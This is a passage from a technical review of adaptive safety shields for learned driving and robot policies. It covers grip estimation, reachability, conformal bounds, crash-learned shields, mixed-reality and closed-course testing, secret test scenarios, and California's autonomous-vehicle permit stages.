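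New measurements on the icy patch would not correct the bound of 5 m/s², because Feng and colleagues' method only replaces such a bound with a tighter one. This is sensible if the quantity cannot change. A designer could add an alarm that returns the shield to its original assumption after, for example, ten readings in a row near 2 m/s², which would be practically impossible if the bound were right. But the car has to brake hard on the ice to get those readings, and by then it may be too late. In most of the experiments, the estimates restarted with each episode, which would help a car that sets out on a colder day but not one that meets ice halfway through a trip.

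The limit k works for gradual changes in slope but not for sudden drops in grip, which can fall from 5 to 2 m/s² within a metre at the edge of an ice patch. If the designer sets k high enough to allow for this, a measurement of 5 m/s² from one metre back supports a lower bound of only 2 m/s², and the shield gains nothing from it. If k is small, the shield can learn from measurements, but its model excludes the sudden drop in grip at an ice patch.

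Designers could divide the road into regions, as Koopman and colleagues propose, and have the car discard its estimates of road conditions as it approaches each bridge or shaded bend. The car would have to recognise those places in time.

### Events inside and outside the family

Both methods cover an irregular event only if it amounts to an unknown value of something already in the model. The table gives examples of how a designer might apply them to a car.

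| Event | What the shield could estimate | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes or a heavy load | Braking strength | It stays within the assumed range and does not get worse during the trip |
| An unmapped hill | The slope at each point | It changes no faster than the model allows |
| Gusts or wheel slip | The probability of each outcome | The model lists the outcome, and the odds are the same as in the data |
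| An oncoming driver who may not give way | Which of two described behaviours applies | The driver behaves in one of those two ways |
| A lane closure in an unknown place | Where it begins | The model contains closures, and a sensor locates them with a known error |
| An officer's hand signal that the model lacks | Nothing | Someone has to add it to the model |

In the river experiment, the unknown was where the robot could safely cross, not how it moved. A car could estimate where a lane closure starts in much the same way. This would not have helped with the part of Waymo's fault that came from failing to recognise construction zones, because a shield cannot estimate the position of something its sensors do not report.

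Measurements change the numbers in Feng and colleagues' formulas, but the formulas, including the definition of safety, stay as the designer wrote them, so more data do not add a new kind of object or rule. If the formulas cover a collision with the vehicle ahead but not a school bus's extended stop arm, the car can measure its brakes perfectly and still drive past the bus.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that sampling alone can never prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. Their shield therefore needs either a complete list of possible next states or a minimum probability that it assumes every real outcome exceeds. Suppose the designer sets that minimum at one in 1,000, but a child runs out from behind a particular kind of parked van once in 100,000 passes. After enough samples without a child, the shield would conclude with high stated confidence that no child can appear.

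## Adaptive shields learned from experience: simulated robots and one real one

A shield can come with a proof only if its designer can write formulas that contain an unknown number, as Feng and colleagues did, or list every outcome an action might have. If nobody can do either, the shield can learn part or all of its model from the movements of the robot it protects. But it then depends on what the robot has already experienced, and many events are irregular because the robot has never encountered them.

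### Correcting a rough model where it fails

One approach starts from an approximate model and tightens the shield wherever the robot moves differently. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, did this on a real robot. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a continuous version of the backward search from a collision. Instead of marking each state as safe or unsafe, it gives every state x a value:

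V(x) = max over controls of [ min over disturbances of ( min over time of ℓ(x(t)) ) ]

ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, which becomes negative in a collision. The disturbances are anything that pushes the robot off its predicted path, within limits that the designer sets. V is therefore the gap the robot can be sure of keeping from now on if it drives as well as possible. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero, and the shield intervenes when V gets close to zero. For a car moving at speed v toward a stationary obstacle a distance D away, with a braking deceleration of b, V is D − v²/2b, which gives the same condition as Feng and colleagues' braking rule.

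Lu and colleagues' method captures local differences between the robot and its model that affect safety, and makes the shield more conservative where they occur. Suppose a car's model assumes braking of 6 m/s², so that at 12 m/s the shield brakes 12 m before an obstacle. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a stretch of gravel, the shield should brake 18 m before an obstacle there, but can keep the shorter distance elsewhere. A shield that assumed gravel everywhere would brake 6 m too early on every good road.

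The team tried the method on a Turtlebot 2, a knee-high research robot on wheels, which learned by trial and error in the real world "with minimal human intervention". A road trial would need to report how many times people intervened, because a person who rescues a robot is doing the job of a safety driver. One rescue a day and one every ten minutes would lead to very different conclusions about the shield.

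The calculation is also hard to extend to traffic. With 100 values for each variable, a robot's position and heading give a million combinations. Adding the robot's speed and rate of turn, and the position, heading and speed of one other vehicle, makes nine variables and 10¹⁸ combinations. Engineers therefore usually calculate V in advance, which makes it difficult to update while the robot is moving. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by starting from an existing safety function, even an unsafe one, and repairing it while the robot operates.

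### Inferring friction from recent movements

A robot's friction or weight affects all its movements, so software can estimate such properties without waiting for a close call. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, predict the robot's next state as a weighted sum:

ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

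The functions g₁ to gₖ are neural networks that describe typical ways a robot can respond to action a in state s. Kwon and colleagues train them in advance and then leave them unchanged. The weights b₁ to bₖ describe the robot as it is now. The software chooses the weights that best fit the observed movements, and does this fast enough to update them while driving. The policy also receives the weights, so it can drive differently on a slippery floor without retraining.

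The shield first checks how close the robot is to danger. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the policy acts freely. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and the shield predicts where each would lead and gives it a score:

score = predicted safety margin − 2LΓ

Γ is an allowance for prediction errors, and L converts a prediction error into a loss of safety margin. The shield picks at random from the best actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score.

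The allowance Γ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks past errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate of 2% and n past errors, it uses the error at rank 0.98(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors, that is the second-largest error. If the next error arises under the same conditions as the earlier ones, it has at most a 2% chance of exceeding Γ. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version, which raises or lowers the allowance as conditions change.

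They tested the method with two simulated robots on four tasks, such as reaching a target between obstacles or pushing an object to a goal. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction changed from one episode to the next. These parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 during training. The hardest tests had more obstacles and used values between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5. They compared the method with six other safe-learning methods, which received the true values of the hidden parameters.

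The full method combined the shield with training that steered the policy away from actions likely to lead to violations. During training, it broke the safety rules less often than the other methods and still did well at the tasks. It also balanced safety and task performance well in the harder tests, where some other methods also had few violations but did much worse at the tasks. The robot was close enough to danger to trigger the shield's full check in 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run.

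### What a 2% bound promises

Kwon and colleagues also proved a bound on the average cost rate, which is the long-run share of time steps in which the robot breaks the safety rule:

average cost rate ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the allowance, 2% in the experiments, and ε reflects how often the shield fails to find a safe action. If the shield always finds one, the bound is 2%. If it fails 20% of the time, the bound is 21.6%. If it never finds one, the bound is 100%, which holds for any robot, even one without a shield. The theorem does not give a value for ε.

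Even the best case, 2%, would be far too weak for a car. At ten steps a second, it allows 720 steps in violation every hour. Each violation counts as 1 however serious it is, so those steps could all be spent slightly too close to a kerb, or they could include driving into a pedestrian. The bound is also a long-run average, so a car that crashed in its first minute and then drove perfectly for years would satisfy it.

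The proof also assumes that prediction errors stay within the allowance as often as intended. The initial check, which lets the policy act freely when danger is far enough away, relies on the distance to danger changing by no more than a fixed amount per step. A child who steps out from behind a parked van breaks that assumption, because the nearest visible hazard may be 30 m away in one step and 4 m away in the next.

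An earlier version, *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, had "provable guarantees" in its subtitle. In the later version, Kwon and colleagues say more cautiously that prediction errors "connect with" bounds on the cost rate. They also name false confidence as a primary risk, since users may trust the probabilities outside the conditions covered by the training data. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection, and reporting how often it triggers and when it fails.

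### Learning what is dangerous from crashes

A shield can also start without a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADVICE, which first lets the robot drive unprotected for 1,000 episodes. ADVICE then labels an action as unsafe if it led directly to a crash, and as safe if it came first in an episode or completed a task. It discards all other actions as inconclusive.

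ADVICE uses a neural network to compress each pair of state and action into a few numbers. The network is trained to place safe examples close together, unsafe examples close together, and the two groups far apart. When the policy proposes an action, ADVICE finds the five nearest examples and allows the action if at least four of them are safe. Otherwise it tests a grid of alternatives and picks the one with the highest expected reward among those that pass. If none passes, it carries out the policy's original action, despite having classified it as unsafe. A car with such a shield would need a separate fallback manoeuvre for these cases.

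Another limitation is that ADVICE labels only the last action before a crash as unsafe. A car that approaches a wall too fast may already be unable to avoid it two seconds before impact. The backward search from a collision would mark those earlier states as unsafe too, but ADVICE can identify them only if they are similar enough to the final moment.

Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a small simulated car driving among obstacles. Once active, ADVICE roughly halved the number of crashes compared with other methods. In one set of tests with randomly placed obstacles, the car still crashed about 50 to 58 times in 1,000 episodes. Those figures exclude the early episodes, when the car has no protection because the shield is still being built. If the car crashes twice as often without the shield, those episodes add roughly 100 crashes. Switching ADVICE on earlier avoids some of them, but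 the shield then learns from fewer examples and prevents fewer crashes later.

A shield has to generalise beyond the exact crashes it has recorded. One rival method stored every action that had caused a crash and blocked any that closely matched. It never blocked an action during training, because the robot's observations contained about 32 numbers and almost never repeated. ADVICE generalised to a modest change of course, where a shield built with randomly placed obstacles cut crashes by more than half on a course with a fixed wall of obstacles. A developer could therefore build a shield from simulated crashes, as long as they resemble those on the road.

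Bethell and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how often ADVICE puts an action in the wrong group, which is about 1.1% if the safe and unsafe clusters are three standard deviations apart. The proof treats a new situation as a known one with some random noise added. This assumption fits an obstacle in a slightly different place, but not the first flooded road a car meets.

### The first encounter with ice

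A shield that corrects its model from local measurements has none from the first patch of ice a car reaches. It still uses the braking distance for a dry road, so it intervenes too late if there is an obstacle on the ice. The shield could do better the next time the car reached the same patch, but to help at a different patch, it would have to recognise that the two are alike.

Kwon and colleagues' shield needs enough movements on slippery road to shift its estimates. If it fits its weights to 90 movements on dry road and 10 on ice, they will mostly reflect dry road. Ordinary conformal prediction is slow for the same reason. If it keeps the last 99 errors, two large errors on ice are enough to widen the allowance. If it keeps the last 999, it needs 20, which take two seconds at ten predictions a second. A car at 12 m/s covers 24 m in that time. A longer memory makes the allowance more precise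 in steady conditions but slower to adjust when they change. The adaptive version can react sooner, but only after an error.

The experiments did not test this kind of change, because the hidden parameters stayed the same within each episode. The shield also relied on functions trained on 1,000 earlier episodes of 1,000 steps each. It can combine those functions in new ways, but if none of them describes a skid, no combination will predict one well.

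ADVICE is the slowest to learn a new danger. In the published algorithm, crashes after the first 1,000 episodes don't add new examples. They only change how many nearby examples must be safe, which can rise from four to five or fall to three. A crash on ice may therefore make the shield stricter everywhere without adding any information about ice.

### Loosening the limits after a quiet period

ADVICE adjusts that number by comparing two crash rates: r for the last three episodes and d for the last 25. It becomes stricter if

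r > d + √(d(1 − d))

and more lenient when r falls to d − √(d(1 − d)). Bethell and colleagues intend this to give the robot more freedom to explore when it has been driving safely.

The formula has some strange effects with so few episodes. If a crash is the only one in the last 25 episodes, r is 33% and the upper limit is about 24%, so the shield becomes stricter. If there was another crash 15 episodes earlier, the limit rises to 35%, and the same crash doesn't change the shield. When there has been no crash in the last three episodes, the shield becomes more lenient only if at least 13 of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash or if none did.

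The second case is the dangerous one for a car, because the shield loosens as soon as it no longer counts the last crash. In a published example with windows of two and ten episodes, the robot crashed in episode 1553 and the shield became stricter. It became more lenient again at episode 1564, when the crash had just dropped out of the longer window, although the obstacles had not changed. At a crash rate of 5%, there is a 28% chance that 25 episodes in a row will pass without a crash by chance alone.

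Longer windows would help, but driving without incident provides little information about how often rare events occur. Suppose a dangerous event occurs once in 10,000 km in one area and once in 100,000 km in another, and it is unclear which area a car is in. The car drives 1,000 km without such an event. The chance of this is about 90% in the first area and 99% in the second, so the drive raises the odds that the car is in the safer area by only about 9%. A shield that relaxed its limits after such a drive would be doing so on almost no evidence.

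Adaptive conformal prediction loosens too. In its standard version, a prediction error larger than the allowance widens it, and a smaller error narrows it slightly. With a target miss rate of 2%, 49 good predictions cancel one bad one, which takes about five seconds at ten predictions a second. These adjustments achieve the chosen miss rate, but they also narrow the allowance during a long smooth drive, just before the car reaches the ice.

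Whether a shield can justifiably loosen its limits depends on the kind of evidence it has. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) starts with a conservative safe set and updates it as the robot gathers information about its own movements. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* also relaxes its initial limits as evidence arrives, and it keeps checking its model against what happens in real time. Ten hard stops on a dry road are good evidence about the car's brakes on that road, so the shield may reasonably shorten the braking distance it allows there. It would not be reasonable to assume that nobody will step into the road because nobody did on ten trips.

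### Widening the margins after a surprise

A shield could instead add restrictions quickly and remove them slowly. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shield that compares each prediction with what happened. If the robot ends up one square away from its predicted position, the shield immediately forbids every square within that distance of a hazard. It then collects 1,000 samples and retrains its model. It removes the extra margin only after 800 correct predictions in a row.

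The test used a simulated robot on a grid of 100 squares, 16 of them holes. The robot normally moved one square at a time, but in a slippery phase it slid one square further. The researchers ran 50 trials and recorded how often the robot reached an unsafe state.

| Method | Unsafe states |
|---|---|
| No shield | 0.77% |
| Ordinary shield | 0.0156% |
| Shield with extra margin | 0.00179% |

The extra margin reduced unsafe states to about a ninth of those with the ordinary shield, and in 60% of the trials the robot reached none. In two of the 50 trials, however, the robot never settled on a working route after the floor returned to normal. It kept repeating the same dangerous move, so it collected no useful data for correcting its model.

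This shield reacts after one surprise, far fewer than the others need. But the robot has to survive that surprise, and the test made this fairly easy because the whole floor became slippery at once. Any move in open space could reveal the change before the robot came near a hole. On a road, a car may first meet a slippery patch right in front of a crosswalk. The simulated robot also moved by whole squares, so any difference from the prediction meant that something had changed. A real car's measurements never match its predictions exactly, so its shield would need a threshold for how large a difference counts as a change. With a low threshold, the shield might never remove the extra margin.

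### Policies that lean on their shield

A shield also affects what the policy learns. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, trained a policy to keep a simulated car in its lane under a shield of the kind that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced. The car stayed on the road, but its momentum often carried it very close to the right edge. The researchers believe the policy relied on the shield, which they call a "crutch", to control the car instead of learning the consequences of its actions. In the video game FlappyBird, another policy trained this way took no unsafe actions but never learned to play.

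The way the trainer assigned rewards probably contributed. When the shield replaced an action, the trainer credited the resulting reward to the action the policy had proposed. If the policy proposed steering off the road and the shield steered back, the policy learned that its proposal had worked well. Politowicz and colleagues' own shield credited the action the car carried out. It also blocked steering towards the edge once the car was halfway there, and the policy learned the task in 40 episodes.

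Another remedy is to penalise the policy whenever the shield intervenes, as Haritz and colleagues did at blind junctions. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues note that some researchers find such penalties make interventions rarer, while others find the penalties harmful. ADVICE offers some evidence that a policy can avoid relying on its shield. It intervened often at first and less as training went on, which Bethell and colleagues attribute to the policy adapting to the shield. However, the shield also loosened, which could explain part of the fall.

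A policy's reliance on its shield matters mainly because the shield can fail. An irregular event can make the shield's model wrong, leaving the policy unprotected in states that the shield kept it out of during training. A test drive with the shield on would not reveal this weakness. A developer could measure it by switching the shield off in a simulator, or by giving the shield a wrong value for road grip, and comparing the policy with one trained without a shield.

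Politowicz and colleagues also warn that a shield that checks only the next step can act too late to overcome a vehicle's momentum. Kwon and colleagues typically look one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors build up over longer periods. With half-second steps, two steps cover one second, but a car at 12 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs two seconds to stop. Every step could therefore look safe until a collision was unavoidable.

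### From a laboratory floor to a street

A Turtlebot 2 weighs about 6 kg and moves at up to about 0.65 m/s. A two-tonne car at 12 m/s has roughly 100,000 times as much kinetic energy. When the robot's shield fails, the robot bumps into a wall and someone turns it round. Learning from mistakes on the real machine is therefore practical for the robot, but a car must not learn this way.

The simulated tasks also leave out most of what went wrong in the road cases. In Bethell and colleagues' tests, the simulator gave the robot a separate set of distance readings for each type of object, so it could never mistake an obstacle for a goal. Uber's software in Tempe failed because it kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Unlike people on real roads, the simulated obstacles do not hesitate, run or wave the car through.

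Some of the methods could still help a car adapt to changes in grip and weight, a narrower problem because the car can measure its own movements. Kwon and colleagues plan to move to physical robots. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues propose testing their shield on a warehouse vehicle whose wheels lose grip. That test would add real sensors and a real floor, but at warehouse speeds and without public traffic.

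## Staging irregular events for a real car before it enters traffic

A simulator can repeat a near-collision thousands of times, but it may misrepresent the brakes, tyres or sensors. A closed track has real tarmac, but testers can't ask a child to run in front of a car there. *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test in which a real car and a real pedestrian move in separate open areas while software places both in one virtual street, where they can collide without anyone getting hurt.

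### From a computer model to a moving car

Chen and colleagues at Ohio State University made staging irregular events for a real car the third step in a test pipeline that ends on public roads. Their example is a neural network that learned by trial and error to brake for pedestrians.

The first stage runs entirely in software. A mathematical model calculates how the car moves, including how its tyres slip, and the CARLA simulator provides the street. The network trained for 1,500 episodes in which two pedestrians walked back and forth over a crosswalk, and its score levelled off after about 800. In the test, it slowed the car from 15 m/s (34 mph) and stopped it before the crosswalk, though it braked abruptly towards the end.

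In the second stage, the control unit that will later be installed in the real car exchanges messages with the simulated car in real time. This exposes transmission delays, as well as commands that no real steering system could follow. The simulated car again stopped before the crosswalk.

The third stage replaces the simulated car with a real one. Precise satellite positioning tracks the car, and an onboard computer moves a virtual copy to match. Virtual sensors on the copy send data to the real control unit. The pedestrian carries a phone that broadcasts position and heading over Bluetooth. If the virtual pedestrian steps in front of the virtual car, the real car should brake on the empty tarmac.

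In the 2025 paper, this stage had only been through a basic check, in which a person drove the car and its path matched that of its virtual copy. The learned policy had not yet controlled the real car, so all the braking results come from a simulated car.

### What the virtual street leaves out

Chen and colleagues report that their car model can be inaccurate at exactly zero speed. This makes it harder to test fallback manoeuvres, most of which end in a standstill. They also note that the virtual street contains no other traffic and that they have not yet studied the effects of delay. If the virtual view lags the car by a tenth of a second at 15 m/s, it shows the car 1.5 m behind its actual position. When the car brakes late, testers then have to work out whether the shield or their own equipment caused the delay.

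The pedestrian cannot see the virtual car, so they will not hesitate or jump back. Chen and colleagues plan to add goggles so that the pedestrian can see the car. The phone does not transmit a raised arm, so the set-up could not yet stage a police officer directing traffic.

The largest gap is in sensing, because the policy receives computer-generated data instead of data from the car's real cameras. To measure how much this matters, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in three partly or fully virtual forms. One driving system was a single network that steered from camera images. The other was modular, with separate software for lidar obstacle detection, planning and control. The table shows how many runs ended in a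 collision or a lane departure.

| Driving system and track | Real run | Software only | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

One network failed in simulation although it drove well in reality, and it passed in simulation in a room where it failed every real run. Tests using a real car with simulated sensors, as in Chen and colleagues' third stage, were little more accurate. The modular system completed all eight real runs when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave it the exact positions of the obstacles, so its failures came from perception.

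Adding virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced the real failure counts, although the samples are small. With this method, a virtual child could run across a real camera image with real glare. The method does not settle how people respond to the car. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which links CARLA to physical robots, identifies the uncertain interactions between human drivers and automated cars as a major open challenge.

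### Learned policies that have driven real vehicles

Several teams have let learned policies control real vehicles, with very different kinds of protection. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, the protection was a conventional rule-based driving program. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, let the learned policy act only when the rule-based program seemed to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy was high. Cao, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, then had the policy learn from data collected while driving. They tested it on an experimental car and demonstrated it at the 2022 Winter Olympics.

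The car reportedly always did at least as well as its default program. This is useful while a policy is still learning, but its value depends on how good the default is. If the default program drives past stopped school buses, a policy that does no worse may do so too.

At Tianjin University, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a policy on an unmanned ground vehicle while a human supervisor protected it by taking over whenever its driving looked risky. Takeovers were frequent early in training and became rarer as the policy came to drive more like the supervisor. The training gave each of the supervisor's actions a value of 1 and the policy's action that it replaced a value of −1. This should make the policy less likely to rely on the supervisor than if it had received credit for the correction. But the result is weak evidence about automatic shields, because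 the supervisor could recognise dangers that nobody had written into a model.

He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, used an automatic shield that removed any action that broke a version of the RSS distance rule. Their policy had no collisions in simulated motorway traffic. They then moved it to a small, low-speed vehicle in an empty laboratory space of 8 m by 8 m. The irregular event was false sensor data that began halfway through a five-second drive. They tested five trained models of their own and five from each of four other methods, with and without the false data. With the false data, 15 of the 20 comparison models turned off course, while all five of theirs kept straight. This supports the robustness of their policy but not the effectiveness of the shield, because there were no other vehicles nearby for the distance rule to apply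 to.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a shield on a small robot in ten trials with real pedestrians. One or two people deliberately crossed the robot's path, and it avoided them every time. The shield's safety value dipped slightly below zero as people passed, perhaps because the wheels slipped or the sensor data arrived late. The shield allowed an extra 5 cm around the robot and each person, so such a dip did not amount to a collision. The paper calls the trials a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison, and ten are too few to rule out a fairly high collision rate.

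The newest method for cars has not been tested on a real one. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) corrects a learned policy only in states where the policy would eventually crash the car but the car could still be steered back to safety. This cut safety incidents by 48% across 1,708 simulated city scenarios. The method's guarantee covers only disturbances that leave the car in a recoverable state.

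### Dummies on a closed course

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan show how outsiders can test a full-size car without the manufacturer's help. They put a Tesla Model 3 running FSD on the university's Mcity track, where a dummy child crossed its path away from any crosswalk and a dummy car turned left in front of it. Both dummies rode on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla, travelling at 20 mph, passed all ten cases, five of each kind. The testers attached only a satellite positioning device to the car, to trigger the dummies at the right moment.

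The team tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, more thoroughly in simulation. It passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk but failed 26 of the 33 in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Uber's software had much the same weakness in Tempe. In one of Autoware's failures, the pedestrian was almost 15 m away at the start, but the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s².

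These tests measure how the whole car performs. If the learned policy brakes for the dummy by itself, the car can pass without the shield being tested. To test the shield, someone has to make the policy choose a dangerous action, such as holding its speed towards the dummy. Cano Córdoba and colleagues did this in the CARLA simulator by making the driving program reckless. Testers on a track would need the developer's help to do the same. They should also run each case with the normal policy, because a fault may affect both the policy and the shield.

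### Four measurements

A shield misses an intervention when it allows a dangerous action although a safe one was available. It intervenes needlessly when it blocks a harmless action. A shield that always brakes never misses an intervention, so a fair test also needs harmless versions of each event, such as a dummy that walks up to the kerb and stops.

Needless interventions are harder to count because the action that the shield blocked never happened. One way to check is to simulate that action. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a test in which a shield corrected a human driver who was trying to race round an oval track. The researchers then simulated the driver's own commands and found that in one bend the vehicle would have left the track, so the correction was necessary. This judgement depends on the simulation, so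 testers should treat close cases as undecided.

Test results also depend on which runs the testers count. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) counted collisions in all 150 runs of a simulated non-driving task, but counted failures to reach the goal only in the 109 runs where the start and goal were on the same side of an obstacle. Likewise, a track test should not penalize a car for failing to arrive when it waits behind a complete road closure.

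Collision and intervention counts from staged tests apply only to the particular policy and shield that were tested together. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, built a safeguard that intervenes only when another action is expected to lead to a clearly better outcome than the current policy would. They judged it by its collision and intervention rates. Because the interventions of such a shield depend on the policy, it has to be tested again whenever the policy changes.

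Testers should measure reaction time from the moment the event becomes detectable until the car starts to brake or steer. This measure can mislead on its own. In Liu and colleagues' left-turn tests, Autoware's average was only 0.24 seconds because it usually slowed down in advance. Testers should therefore also record the smallest gap and the speed of any impact.

Finally, testers should record where the car stops after the fallback manoeuvre, whom it blocks, and whether it can safely drive on. Guan and Li note that existing shields generally do not check whether the original policy can cope with the car's state after an intervention. Testers should keep recording for several minutes, because the Cruise car in San Francisco made its worst decision after it had stopped.

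### A test programme for a shield

The table sets out a possible programme for a closed course. Testers should take all four measurements each time, but the most informative ones vary by event.

| Event | How to stage it | Most informative measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Send out a dummy at various speeds and distances | Missed interventions, and impact speed if the car cannot stop |
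| Sensor covered or disconnected | Put film over a lens or unplug a cable, with a foam car ahead | Time from the fault until the car slows down |
| Delayed data | Hold back the sensor data for a set time | Time to react, for delays within and beyond the shield's assumptions |
| Changed grip | Wet a slippery strip in front of an obstacle | Missed interventions, with and without earlier laps on dry road |
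| Human traffic direction | Have a uniformed figure signal "stop", then lower its arm | Moving off too early (missed), or obeying a bystander (needless) |
| Two faults at once | Combine any of the above | State after the fallback manoeuvre |

The pedestrian tests should include cases in which the car cannot stop in time. At 20 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 10 m to stop. If the dummy steps out 8 m ahead, braking hard reduces the impact speed from 20 mph to about 12 mph. Liu and colleagues left out cases they classed as infeasible. Testers who did the same could overlook a design like Uber's, which did not brake hard merely to soften an impact. After some of these impacts, testers could leave the dummy beside or under the car and see whether the car moves off.

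An unplugged camera is an easy sensor fault for software to detect because the data stop arriving. A smeared lens or a frozen camera is harder to detect because images still arrive, and a frozen camera may keep sending a clear picture of an empty road. Testers can imitate a frozen camera by repeating an old image with a new time stamp.

To test how a shield handles a change in grip, testers should drive the car over a wet strip both before and after dry laps. The difference in when the car brakes on the strip measures how much an adaptive shield's learning on the dry road delays its braking on the wet one.

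The five events form ten pairs, so with five levels of severity for each event there are 25 single tests but 250 paired ones. Testers can start with faults that tend to occur together, such as poor grip and blurred cameras in heavy rain. They can also look for rules that conflict. For example, the algorithm published by He and colleagues forbids the car to accelerate if the vehicle ahead is too close, and to slow down if the vehicle behind is too close. If both are too close and there is no room to change lanes, the car can only keep its current speed and lane. A test with only a pedestrian dummy or only a tailgating car would not reveal this conflict.

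### Why some scenarios have to stay secret

A developer who knows the tests can pass them without making the car much safer, even without meaning to cheat. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its shield on the same 50 scenarios, and each version independently has a 90% chance of passing each scenario. The best version will probably pass 48 or 49, so it will seem to fail only 2% to 4% of the time. On 50 new scenarios, it would fail five on average.

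An independent tester should therefore keep some scenarios secret and use them only on the finished version. Liu and colleagues randomise the traffic on each simulated lap for a similar reason. But the developer needs the details of a scenario to repair a fault, and once they are shared, the scenario no longer works as a secret test. The tester therefore has to keep writing new ones, and it would help to include firefighters, road workers and others who see what cars do in unusual places.

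Randomised traffic can reveal faults that nobody was looking for. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a car entering a small roundabout sometimes left Autoware stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. But the simulator can only recombine what its designers put into it, so it might produce thousands of strange encounters at roundabouts without ever including a power cut or another car throwing a pedestrian into the lane.

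The same limit affects attempts to turn test results into a crash rate. Testers stage rare events far more often than they occur on the road, and can correct for this with a method called importance sampling, which both Liu's and Cao's teams used:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The crash rate on the road is estimated as (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), where N is the number of runs, I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the frequencies of event xᵢ on the road and in the test. Suppose a child runs out once in 10,000 passes of a street, and testers stage this in half of their 1,000 runs. Each crash with the child then counts as 0.0002 of a crash, so four of them give an estimate of one crash in 1.25 million passes. If children run out ten times as often as assumed, the true rate is ten times higher. For most irregular events nobody knows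 p, and an event that is missing from the tests adds nothing to the sum, however often it happens on the road.

Testers can roughly estimate how many events they have missed by asking two teams to list events separately. Suppose one team lists 40 events, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's events. If its 30 events are also half of all events, there are about 60 in total, and ten are on neither list. This assumes that the teams think independently. Engineers who have read the same accident reports will tend to list the same events and overlook the same ones, so the true number of missing events is probably higher.

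## Trials on public roads: permits, mileage and what they can show

A car on a public road can encounter events that no test designer thought of. But each of these events is rare, and a mistake can injure people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Regulators therefore let companies onto the road in stages.

### California's three stages

California's current rules date from 28 April 2026. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV calls them the most comprehensive in the country. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing stages, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial use. The table shows what a company needs for a driverless car of ordinary size.

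| Stage | Driver's seat | Driving required first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trained safety driver | Tests under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads | Safety case, driver training programme |
| Driverless testing | Empty | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | Safety case, one year of system failures, collisions and hard braking |
| Deployment | Empty | 50,000 driverless miles | Safety case, one year of collisions, hard braking and immobilised cars |

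A company has to spread the miles throughout the operational domain. Lorries need ten times as many miles at each stage. A company may carry passengers during testing but may not charge them. To sell robotaxi rides, it also has to meet separate California Public Utilities Commission requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's analysis *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

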